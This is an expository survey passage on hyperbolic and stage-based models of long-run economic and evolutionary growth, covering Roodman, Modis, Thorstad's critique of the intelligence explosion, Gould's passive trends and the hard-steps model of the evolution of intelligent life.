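Von Foerster and his colleagues also explained why human growth might take this form. Exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two separate villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% a year combined. But if people copy each other's inventions, a large population can grow faster than its parts would on their own.

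The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in 1993. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Output is A · P^α, where A is technology and P is population. Land is limited, so α is below 1 and extra people add less and less.
2. Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence. Better technology therefore supports more people instead of making them richer, and P^(1−α) rises in proportion to A.
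3. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it, so the growth rate of A is g · P, where g is a constant.
4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is g · P / (1−α). This is von Foerster's equation with B = 1.

Kremer found a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using population estimates from one million BC to 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds much the same pattern in De Long's world product series, where growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. Hanson divided this same series into modes.

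*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) rejects the division into stages. If a quantity follows the simplest hyperbola, its reciprocal falls along a straight line. According to this analysis, the reciprocal of world economic output does so, with no break between an age of stagnation and an age of growth. The only clear departure is recent and toward slower growth. This test is weak for modern times, however, because the reciprocals of large values are all close to zero.

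### A hyperbola with accidents

Roodman's paper, which dates from 2020 and which he posted as a preprint in 2026, adds chance to the hyperbola. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push growth up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows, because the size of the economy determines how fast it grows next. In simplified form, his model is:

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ covers steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. Roodman fitted the model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion, which is four million people at $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

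He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With that value and no losses or shocks, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 68, 47 and so on, and all of them, including the first, take about 315 years in total.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The real series mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Simulations that start from 2019 reach infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that a simulation never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

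The predicted date depends on the data used. If the series begins in one million BC, the median year is 2060 when the figures after 1950 are annual, but 2041 when there is one per decade. The model fitted to this longer series also gives a 98% chance that growth never takes off from the tiny economy of one million BC, which would make actual history very unlikely. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because language may have changed how ideas spread.

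In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, Roodman interprets the infinities as a sign that the human system is unstable and could soar or collapse. He does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

Roodman also used the model to test for stages. He fitted it only to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he added each earlier figure before forecasting the next. Three such results in a row are unlikely under a smooth hyperbola with random shocks, so they are good evidence that the industrial revolution was a break, as Hanson holds. The same test cannot settle whether farming was also a break,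 because the fitting procedure often fails on the earliest data alone and becomes stable around 1500.

That limit also counts against a popular version of the hyperbolic view. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. But with only the data available in their time, they could hardly have fitted Roodman's curve.

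### Garfinkel's objection to the data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to distinguish a hyperbola from a single jump. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted von Foerster's equation to population up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That interval includes zero, so even if the figures were accurate, they would not rule out exponential growth before the industrial revolution.

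Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. He argued that if population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But he agreed that this argument depends on a shaky population estimate for the year 1. If that estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the factor falls to about 100, which is quite possible. Christiano provisionally accepted that one cannot tell from the data whether growth accelerated between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

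He did not accept that this favours stages. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and growth rises more or less continuously. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a neat sum of exponentials. The exchange of crops after Columbus, especially maize and potatoes, also gave population a one-off boost.

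Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones, including slow transport, little education, dependence on plants and animals for energy, and almost no organised research. Christiano objected that many separate causes should produce gradual change unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel thinks some of them did lead to others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and cheap coal could power the machines.

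Neither Garfinkel nor Hanson claimed to have settled whether growth came in stages. Garfinkel considers a sudden transition at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply on the blog Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". This weakens his forecast in particular, because two of his three speed-ups depend on the doubling time of the hunting mode.

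In another copy of the same discussion, Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly argued against B = 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinity. He is open to the idea that growth came in stages, but he knows of no simple theory that produces them. He also doubts that stages would make the future calmer. If Hanson's pattern continued, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last a few months, and the next would last less than a day. The lengths of the stages would add up to a finite time, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do.

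### The misfit since about 1960

Recent growth fits neither reading well. Population was the first to depart from its hyperbolic trend. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's second step no longer held, because people in most countries had fewer children as they became richer.

World product has also fallen behind Roodman's model, dropping steadily among its simulated histories from 1960 on. With B = 0.55 and an end date of 2047, the hyperbola implies growth of almost 7% in 2020. But world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. Because of this slower growth, adding the 19 years of data after 2000 delays the median end date in Roodman's preferred series by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

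Hanson's preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. If industry caught up with the old economy in 2020, the doubling time should have fallen to about 12 or 13 years by then. The latest doubling took 19 years, or about 16 with De Long's allowance for better goods.

The evidence supports the basic idea of a mode better than it supports Hanson's numbers. Income per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. We would expect this constant growth in an exponential mode, but not on a hyperbola. Total output has not grown at a constant rate, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

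### Stages without growth rates

Biologists have a version of the stage view without doubling times. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe a small number of changes that reorganised life. In most of them, units that had reproduced separately joined into a larger whole and could then reproduce only as part of it. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, and single cells formed animals and plants. Other transitions, such as the origin of the genetic code, changed how life stores or passes on information. Szathmáry's revised 2015 list has seven transitions, ending with human language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

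Language is the transition most relevant to intelligence. Before language, Roodman suggests, a better way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. Afterwards, people could pass on almost any idea in a conversation. Language changed how people passed on ideas, but they still did their thinking with brains.

Most of the other transitions were not gains in intelligence. Plants are multicellular but have no brains, and an insect colony can be tightly organised even though each insect has a tiny brain. The list is also too uneven to serve as a growth curve, because it ranks changes by how deeply they reorganised reproduction and inheritance, not by their effect on the pace of later change.

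Barron, Halina and Klein apply the idea of transitions to nervous systems. Their five architectures, from the diffuse net of a hydra to the human brain, are "decentralised", "centralised", "recurrent", "laminated" and "reflective". They count a change as a transition if it alters what can evolve afterwards. Natural selection may favour a new arrangement simply because it is more efficient or survives damage better, and new mental abilities can evolve from it much later. For example, loops made working memory possible in insects.

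This theory can explain jumps in ability without larger brains or a new material. But it does not require each stage to be faster than the last. Insects and vertebrates are separate branches that have both been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so the five architectures do not follow one another in time as hunting, farming and industry do.

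## The view that the acceleration is levelling off

Hyperbolas and growth modes both imply that faster change is still to come. Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he argued that change had been fastest around 1990 and that major milestones would then arrive further and further apart.

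### From gaps to added complexity

Modis starts by defining how important a milestone is:

importance = added complexity × time until the next milestone

An event matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. He then treats all the milestones on his list as equally important, since he kept only the greatest ones. The complexity that a milestone adds, ΔC, therefore depends only on the gap that follows it, ΔT:

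ΔC = I / ΔT

Here I is the importance of each milestone, which is the same for all of them. Setting I to 1 and measuring time in years reproduces his figures. Modern physics, which he dates to 1900, added 1/50, or 0.020, because the next milestone (the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) came 50 years later. That milestone added 1/45, or 0.022, because the Internet came 45 years after it. Korotayev uses the same numbers but calls them the rate of major shifts.

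Modis expects complexity to accumulate along a logistic curve. The amount added by each milestone then follows the slope of that curve, which is a symmetrical, bell-shaped hump:

ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

M is the ceiling on total complexity, α sets the steepness and x₀ is the position of the peak. The variable x is the milestone's number on the list, from 1 for the Big Bang to 28 for the Internet. Modis uses this number instead of the date because recent milestones are so close together that neither a logistic nor an exponential curve in calendar time can fit them.

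Modis also fitted an exponential for comparison, in which each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much as the one before. Each gap between milestones is then about 2.1 times shorter than the last, and such gaps add up to a finite time, as in Panov's series. Modis's "exponential" is therefore a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time, much like Korotayev's. Modis and Korotayev agree on all but the most recent part of the record.

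### A peak around 1990

The logistic fit put the peak at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. Modis repeated the forecasts twenty years later in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022):

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

If the exponential trend had held, there would have been five new milestones by 2022, but Modis saw none that ranked with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is good evidence against the exponential but weak evidence for a decline. If the gaps between milestones had stopped shrinking at 45 years, the next one would have been due in 2040, so none would have appeared by 2022 in that case either.

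The statistical case for the peak was also weak. Modis gives the logistic fit a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%, but data that followed the exponential would fit it this badly about three times in ten. By his own account, the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the last point. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years between the DNA milestone and the Internet, but the gap in his list is 45 years. He also had to supply most of the twentieth-century dates himself, and he assigned those points an average error because he had no spread of dates to calculate their errors from.

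Because the hump is symmetrical, future gaps must lengthen in the same way that past gaps shrank, until they last billions of years. Modis inferred from this that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but that result comes from his choice of a symmetrical formula. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes cosmic development in the first few billion years as decelerating, which fits badly with one accelerating curve that starts at the Big Bang.

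### AI as the fourteenth milestone

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) restricted the analysis to humans, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. He gathered 128 events from Carl Sagan, Paul Boyer, a list he made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 ChatGPT suggestions that he checked and edited. Four other scientists added one or two events each. Modis grouped the events into 14 milestones and dated the last, AI, to 2023.

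The table shows the recent part of the series. The last three rows contain his forecasts, apart from the date of AI.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
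| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | 29 | 0.035 |
| Milestone 15 | 2052 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Milestone 16 | 2092 | 71 | 0.014 |

A second fit, using only the 56 events that appear at least twice in the data, puts milestone 15 in 2050. Modis suggests this milestone could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

Every observed gap in the table is shorter than the one before it, so the decline appears only in the forecast. The curve bends because the last two gaps shrank less than usual, by factors of 1.25 and 1.6, whereas the two before them shrank by factors of more than 2. Modis acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and that the six latest milestones largely determine his forecasts. Those six provide only five values, because the value for AI can't be known until the next milestone.

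The peak has also moved. The 2002 fit placed it at about 1990, with a minimum gap of about 38 years between milestones. AI then came 28 years after the Internet, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 14 years later than the exponential one. The new fit places the peak between the Internet and AI, with a minimum gap of 26 years and a ceiling on total complexity 41% higher than the 2002 fit's. In both fits, the peak fell just before the newest milestone on the list.

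A deeper problem is that Modis never measures complexity independently of the gaps between milestones. When AI arrived ten years early, the complexity credited to the Internet rose by more than a third, although nothing about the Internet had changed. On the 2002 list, the formula makes the DNA milestone add over 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, only because the next milestone came so much sooner. Assuming that all milestones are equally important is a strong assumption, even if people remember recent events no better than old ones.

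### Slower growth or actual decline

If milestones add less and less complexity, the total still rises. In 2002, Modis accordingly forecast that complexity would grow more slowly. In 2022, he forecast that complexity itself would fall, although the data and the curve were the same. He had reinterpreted the hump as complexity and its running total as entropy, which he defined as information content:

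complexity = rate of change of entropy

He illustrates this with the physicist Sean Carroll's example of cream in coffee. The cup's contents are easy to describe before the cream mixes in and after it has fully mixed, but hard to describe in between, when the cream forms swirls. Entropy rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls.

The analogy only weakly supports a forecast about society. A cup of coffee is roughly a closed system, whereas Modis calls the world of his milestones an open one. He also concedes that his equation does not hold in general. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps the forecast for around 2050 but calls the milestone method a heuristic indicator and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

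The 2026 paper also suggests that slowing population growth is a cause. On Modis's fitted curve, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity, which is roughly how long a newborn takes to start contributing. Modis does not present this as proof. The explanation depends on people being the only source of new ideas, so it would stop applying if machines did much of the inventing.

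### Korotayev's reading of the end date

Korotayev also expects a slowdown, but his argument does not depend on a hump. He interprets the end date of a hyperbola as a warning that the pattern must soon break. His main precedent is population, which left von Foerster's curve about half a century before the curve's end date. World output also left its hyperbola around then, and Korotayev takes 1973 as the turning point for both.

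Fomin's calculations imply that the rate of major shifts is proportional to population, so once population stops following a hyperbola, that rate should stop following one too.

Korotayev cites other researchers who had found signs of slower growth in science, technology and the economy. One of them, David LePoire, attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment.

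The link with population better supports the view that the pace of major shifts will stop rising than the view that it will fall. Korotayev's formula gives one major shift every 26 years for 1975, when world population was about 4 billion. If the rate is proportional to population, it would be about one every ten years at 11 billion, which the United Nations projected in 2019 for the end of this century. The pace would then level off at a higher rate than ever before, and would fall only if population fell. There are too few recent milestones to test this yet, since Modis's original list and Panov's each have only one entry after 1973.

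### Obstacles to further growth

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argues that natural growth is always logistic, so every exponential eventually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he expects new ones to keep replacing the old and thinks the final limits are too distant to matter. Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off in turn. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves trace an S. Even if he is right, the principle does not give the height of the larger curve, which is what he and Kurzweil disagree about.

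In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the causes of growth, rather than the shape of a curve, to dispute the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Under Moore's law, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who works on them.

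Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better chips, for instance, require mines, factories and power supplies as well as designs. Physical limits are also getting closer. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits risk overheating, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

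Thorstad argues that, because of these obstacles, those who predict an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, and he finds their arguments inadequate. He does not claim that the obstacles make an explosion impossible, and they don't indicate when a slowdown would occur.

### The case for continued acceleration

Defenders of an intelligence explosion argue that gains in intelligence feed back into the design of more intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. He cited Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and whose ability led to the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing cannot show that the relationship will persist, and that many people more intelligent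 than Turing could not have done what he did.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, expresses the feedback as a ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

If the design effort applied to a system rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty of improving it falls in the same proportion, its intelligence grows hyperbolically. Bostrom cited Moore's law as evidence that the difficulty falls this way, but he assumed that chips had improved with roughly constant effort. That assumption was wrong, because chip research rose 18-fold.

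Progress can still accelerate as research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that machines can do in a given time. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, allow for ideas getting harder to find.

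His figures for Moore's law leave a lot of room for such feedback. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. Companies supplied the extra research by spending more and employing more people. If each doubling of chip capacity had itself raised research output by more than 15%, progress would have accelerated.

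Thorstad doubts that ability keeps pace with hardware in this way. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results are less discouraging than they sound, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now one such measure, at least for self-contained software tasks.

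The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the time it takes to build factories and run experiments could limit the overall speed-up however capable the machines become. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit twenty years of progress into two.

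## The view that evolution has no general tendency toward intelligence

Kurzweil, Hanson and Modis disagree about the shape of the curve, but each looks for a process that raised it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no such process is needed to explain the rise of complex life. In *Full House* (1996), he explained that rise as a by-product of life's simple beginnings and treated human intelligence as an accident that would probably not recur if evolution started again.

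### Spreading out from a lower limit

Gould argues that the first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be. He also argues that natural selection has no general tendency toward complexity, because it adapts organisms to local conditions, which favour more complexity in some places and less in others. Many parasites, for instance, have lost organs that their free-living ancestors had. Lineages can therefore become more or less complex, but the simplest can only stay that simple or become more complex. Over time, the maximum complexity of living things rises, while much of life remains as simple as bacteria. The same reasoning applies to intelligence, since no organism can have fewer than zero neurons.

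A small random walk shows the effect. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 1. At each step, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. The table gives the average number of lineages at each level.

| Level | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 384 | 252 |
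| 2 | 0 | 256 | 256 | 210 |
| 3 | 0 | 256 | 256 | 210 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 120 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 120 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The highest level rises from 1 to 11 and the average from 1 to 3.1, even though lineages above level 1 are as likely to fall as to rise. Level 1 remains the most common level throughout. By the end, however, three-quarters of the lineages are above it, so the walk matches Gould's picture of a mostly bacterial world only if moves between levels are rare or simple lineages multiply faster than complex ones.

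Biologists call such a rise a passive trend, even if natural selection causes every change. *Evolutionary Trends*, a review article, follows the biologist Daniel McShea in calling a trend passive if the forces on different lineages push in different directions, and driven if they mostly push the same way.

### How to tell passive from driven

In 1994, McShea proposed three tests for distinguishing driven trends from passive ones. One is whether the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest, as in a driven trend, or stay near the lower limit of complexity, as in a passive one. Bacteria still exist, so the minimum for life as a whole has stayed near that limit. This is weaker evidence for a passive trend than it seems, because a few unchanging lineages would keep the minimum low even if most others were becoming more complex.

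Another test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts the increases and decreases in complexity. The ancestor has to be well above the lower limit of complexity because, as *Evolutionary Trends* explains, the descendants of a very simple species will probably be more complex than it was, whether the trend is passive or driven.

The subclade test examines one branch of the family tree that lies far from the limit. In the random walk, lineages at level 8 spread symmetrically. Two steps later, on average, a quarter are at level 6, half at level 8 and a quarter at level 10. If 70% of moves went upward, 9% would be at level 6, 42% at level 8 and 49% at level 10. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, extended this approach to divide a trend into passive and driven portions, and applied it to the size of fossil rodents, among other cases.

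The answer can also depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* describes how a trend can be passive overall but driven within every branch, if some branches move up and others down. So a passive trend across all animals would not rule out a driven trend toward larger brains in primates.

### What the tests have found

Most of the traditional evidence for rising complexity consists of selected examples. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, objected that examples of increases, such as the folding of the vertebrate brain, prove little without a count of the decreases, such as the loss of bones from the vertebrate skull. He distinguished four types of complexity. Two are based on the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in an organism, and two on the number of levels at which these are nested. For animals as a whole, he found good evidence of a trend in only one type,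 and only in the early part of the past 540 million years.

In *The hierarchical structure of organisms* (2001), McShea later ranked organisms by levels of nesting. The lowest level is a simple cell, such as a bacterium. The next is a complex cell, which arose from an association of simpler ones. Above that are a multicellular body and then a colony of such bodies. Sublevels show how far the parts have merged into a single individual. The highest level reached rose from the early history of life until soon after animals became common. On one reading of the fossils, almost all the sublevels appeared in order.

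The waiting times between sublevels may also have shrunk, which would support an accelerating curve. McShea calls this finding tentative because he had not yet checked for biases in the fossil record. His scale is a poor proxy for intelligence, since a human body ranks below a well-integrated colony of bryozoans, tiny aquatic animals with very simple nervous systems.

A rising maximum fits both a passive and a driven trend, so Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, tested directly for a bias. Because the major transitions are too few for statistics, Marcot and McShea used "minor transitions", which are changes in how far a group of cells or animals functions as one individual. Among green algae, for example, *Gonium* is a small plate of similar cells, while *Volvox* is a hollow ball of many cells, only some of which reproduce. They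 took published family trees for groups from across the tree of life and compared the rate of increases with the rate of decreases. Most of their analyses could not reject equal rates, and several groups showed some bias toward decrease.

This is direct evidence against a strong upward drive, but it does not prove that the rates are equal, because a modest bias could easily go unnoticed in a small family tree. It also concerns nesting rather than brains or behaviour, so it is a better test of Gould's general argument than of his conclusion about intelligence.

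### Why observers find a rising line behind them

In the random walk, only one of the 1,024 possible paths reaches level 11 in ten steps, and it goes up every time. If the inhabitants of level 11 were the only ones able to study history, they would see an unbroken ascent behind them and might mistake it for a law of nature. The lineages that followed the other 1,023 paths would be better evidence of how the process works.

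Humans are in a similar position. Standish (2000), in *Evolution in the Multiverse*, argues that observers should expect to see complexity increase over time, whether or not evolution generally tends toward it. Their history must end with complex, self-aware beings, because only such beings can ask the question. It probably began simply, because simple starts are by far the most common among histories that could lead to observers. Standish sets this argument in a theory of many parallel universes, but the point about observer selection does not depend on it.

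The human lineage is therefore a biased sample, and a curve that follows it from the first cells through early mammals and apes to people would rise even if evolution had no general direction. Standish thinks the same bias affects other species on Earth, because the process that produced humans also produced them. Only life that evolved separately would be free of it. As a substitute for such life, he compares two computer systems, Avida and Tierra, in which self-copying programs mutate and compete.

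In Avida, the programs grew more complex, but largely by evolving the ability to solve arithmetic problems that researchers had set. In Tierra, Standish found no increase in complexity and, if anything, a drift toward simplicity. The comparison suggests that mutation and competition alone need not produce complexity and that the demands of the environment matter. But both simulated worlds were far smaller and simpler than Earth, so they cannot show what billions of years of real evolution would usually produce.

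### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter extended the idea of observer selection in 1983, starting from a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, and the Sun's stable life lasts about 10 billion years, so evolution had used roughly half the time available. Carter saw no reason for the speed of evolution to be related to the lifetime of a star.

If intelligent observers usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves beside a much younger Sun. If they usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales would be an unexplained coincidence. But if they usually need far longer, most planets never produce any. On the rare planets that do, observers must evolve within the star's lifetime, and they would typically find that much of the available time had passed. Carter concluded that our evolution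 depended on one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) describes such a step as necessary for intelligent life but "against the odds within the allowed time".

The model also predicts when the steps occur. On a planet where all of them happen in time, each successful sequence of dates is about equally likely, as if someone had dropped points at random on a line. On average, the points divide the line into equal parts:

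average date of step m = m · T / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of hard steps and T is how long the planet stays habitable. If T is 10 billion years and there is one hard step, that step happens after 5 billion years on average, close to when humans actually appeared. Carter therefore first settled on one or two steps. Later research suggested that Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun's stable life ends. If T is only 5.7 billion years, humans appeared 80% of the way through, and the best fit is four steps.

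These estimates are imprecise. With four hard steps, the date of the last one has a standard deviation of about 0.9 billion years, so the date humans arrived is not enough to rule out either one hard step or ten.

Equal average gaps between hard steps differ from the milestone curves of Kurzweil and Modis, in which gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Both patterns could hold if most milestones were easy steps that quickly followed a hard one. In that case, the recent acceleration would not indicate how long the next hard step might take.

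### The 2025 reassessment

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They collected candidate steps from eight publications and focused on the five most popular. These are roughly evenly spaced, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years, and each seems to have happened only once. The table shows how each could look unique without being improbable.

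| Candidate step | Publications that list it | Possible explanation of its uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 of 8 | Other origins died out, or established life prevented new ones |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 of 8 | The first bacteria to manage it outcompeted later attempts |
| Complex cells | 6 of 8 | Similar partnerships between simple cells died out |
| Multicellular animals | 4 of 8 | Animals quickly filled the available niches, or similar groups died out |
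| *Homo sapiens* | 8 of 8 | Humans drove similar species to extinction |

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily evidence of a repeated event could disappear. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of algae and land plants. *Paulinella* acquired it separately, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

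Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow change in Earth's atmosphere. People cannot live long-term with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but there was probably too little even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago. Payne and colleagues (2009) found that the size of the largest organisms rose in steps, with complex cells and later with multicellular life, and that each step came during or soon after a rise in oxygen.

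Oxygen levels better explain why humans did not appear before 400 million years ago than why they took most of the time since then to appear. It is also uncertain how much oxygen the first animals needed. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not falsified it.

In reply, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the environmental delays. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to oxygenate the air, and at least another billion passed between the first complex cells and the changes that opened the way for large animals. If the next hard step cannot occur during these delays, which add up to D years, the average date of the last step becomes:

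(n · T + D) / (n + 1)

The table uses a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and total delays of 1.5 billion years. The actual date to match is about 4.56 billion years after Earth formed.

| Hard steps | Average date of the last, without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 billion years | 4.3 billion years |
| 3 | 4.3 billion years | 4.65 billion years |
| 4 | 4.56 billion years | 4.9 billion years |

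The best fit drops from four steps to two or three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. The two sides now differ mainly on whether such events were unlikely, and observations of other planets could help settle that. Astronomers will almost certainly find no planet with an oxygen-rich atmosphere made by life if Watson is right, but such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right. Because oxygen can also build up without life, Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it.

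### Intelligence that evolved more than once

A passive trend does not by itself make intelligence a fluke. In the random walk, a given lineage has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching level 11 in ten steps, but among 1,024 lineages, on average one will. Gould's conclusion therefore needs evidence that intelligence is rare even with so many lineages.

The palaeontologist Giovanni Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, argues that it is not. He looks for animals that combine general problem-solving ability, social life, tool use and some form of culture, and counts at least eight separate origins within the last 100 million years:

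- octopuses, squid and cuttlefish;
- parrots;
- crows and their relatives;
- elephants;
- whales and dolphins;
- apes;
- Old World monkeys, such as baboons and macaques;
- New World monkeys, such as capuchins.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and the designs vary from place to place in ways that hint at gradual improvement. Goffin's cockatoos make different tools and use them in sequence. One octopus species carries objects and later assembles them into a shelter. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had no brain, so the two groups would have evolved their abilities separately.

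The count of eight is high, since five of the groups are mammals with the same basic brain plan, and the evidence for culture in octopuses is weak. A stricter count would include only mammals, birds and cephalopods (which include octopuses). Even three cases are useful evidence because they are partly free of observer selection, since our existence required intelligence to evolve in our own lineage but not in crows or octopuses.

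The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Rospars also concluded, in a 2013 review, that long-term trends in hierarchical organisation, body size, biodiversity and brains are real and general. He criticised arguments that evolution could not lead to intelligence elsewhere. His conclusion about trends is compatible with Marcot and McShea's result, because a trend can be real and widespread without a bias in individual lineages.

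### Why the cases are so recent

Mussini's eight cases are recent compared with the more than 500 million years of animal history, and he finds no convincing earlier candidates. Troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains relative to body size, were only about level with ostriches and chickens on that measure. A cooler climate might have favoured large brains in warm-blooded animals, but parrots, primates and elephants evolved theirs in warm regions, and octopuses are not warm-blooded.

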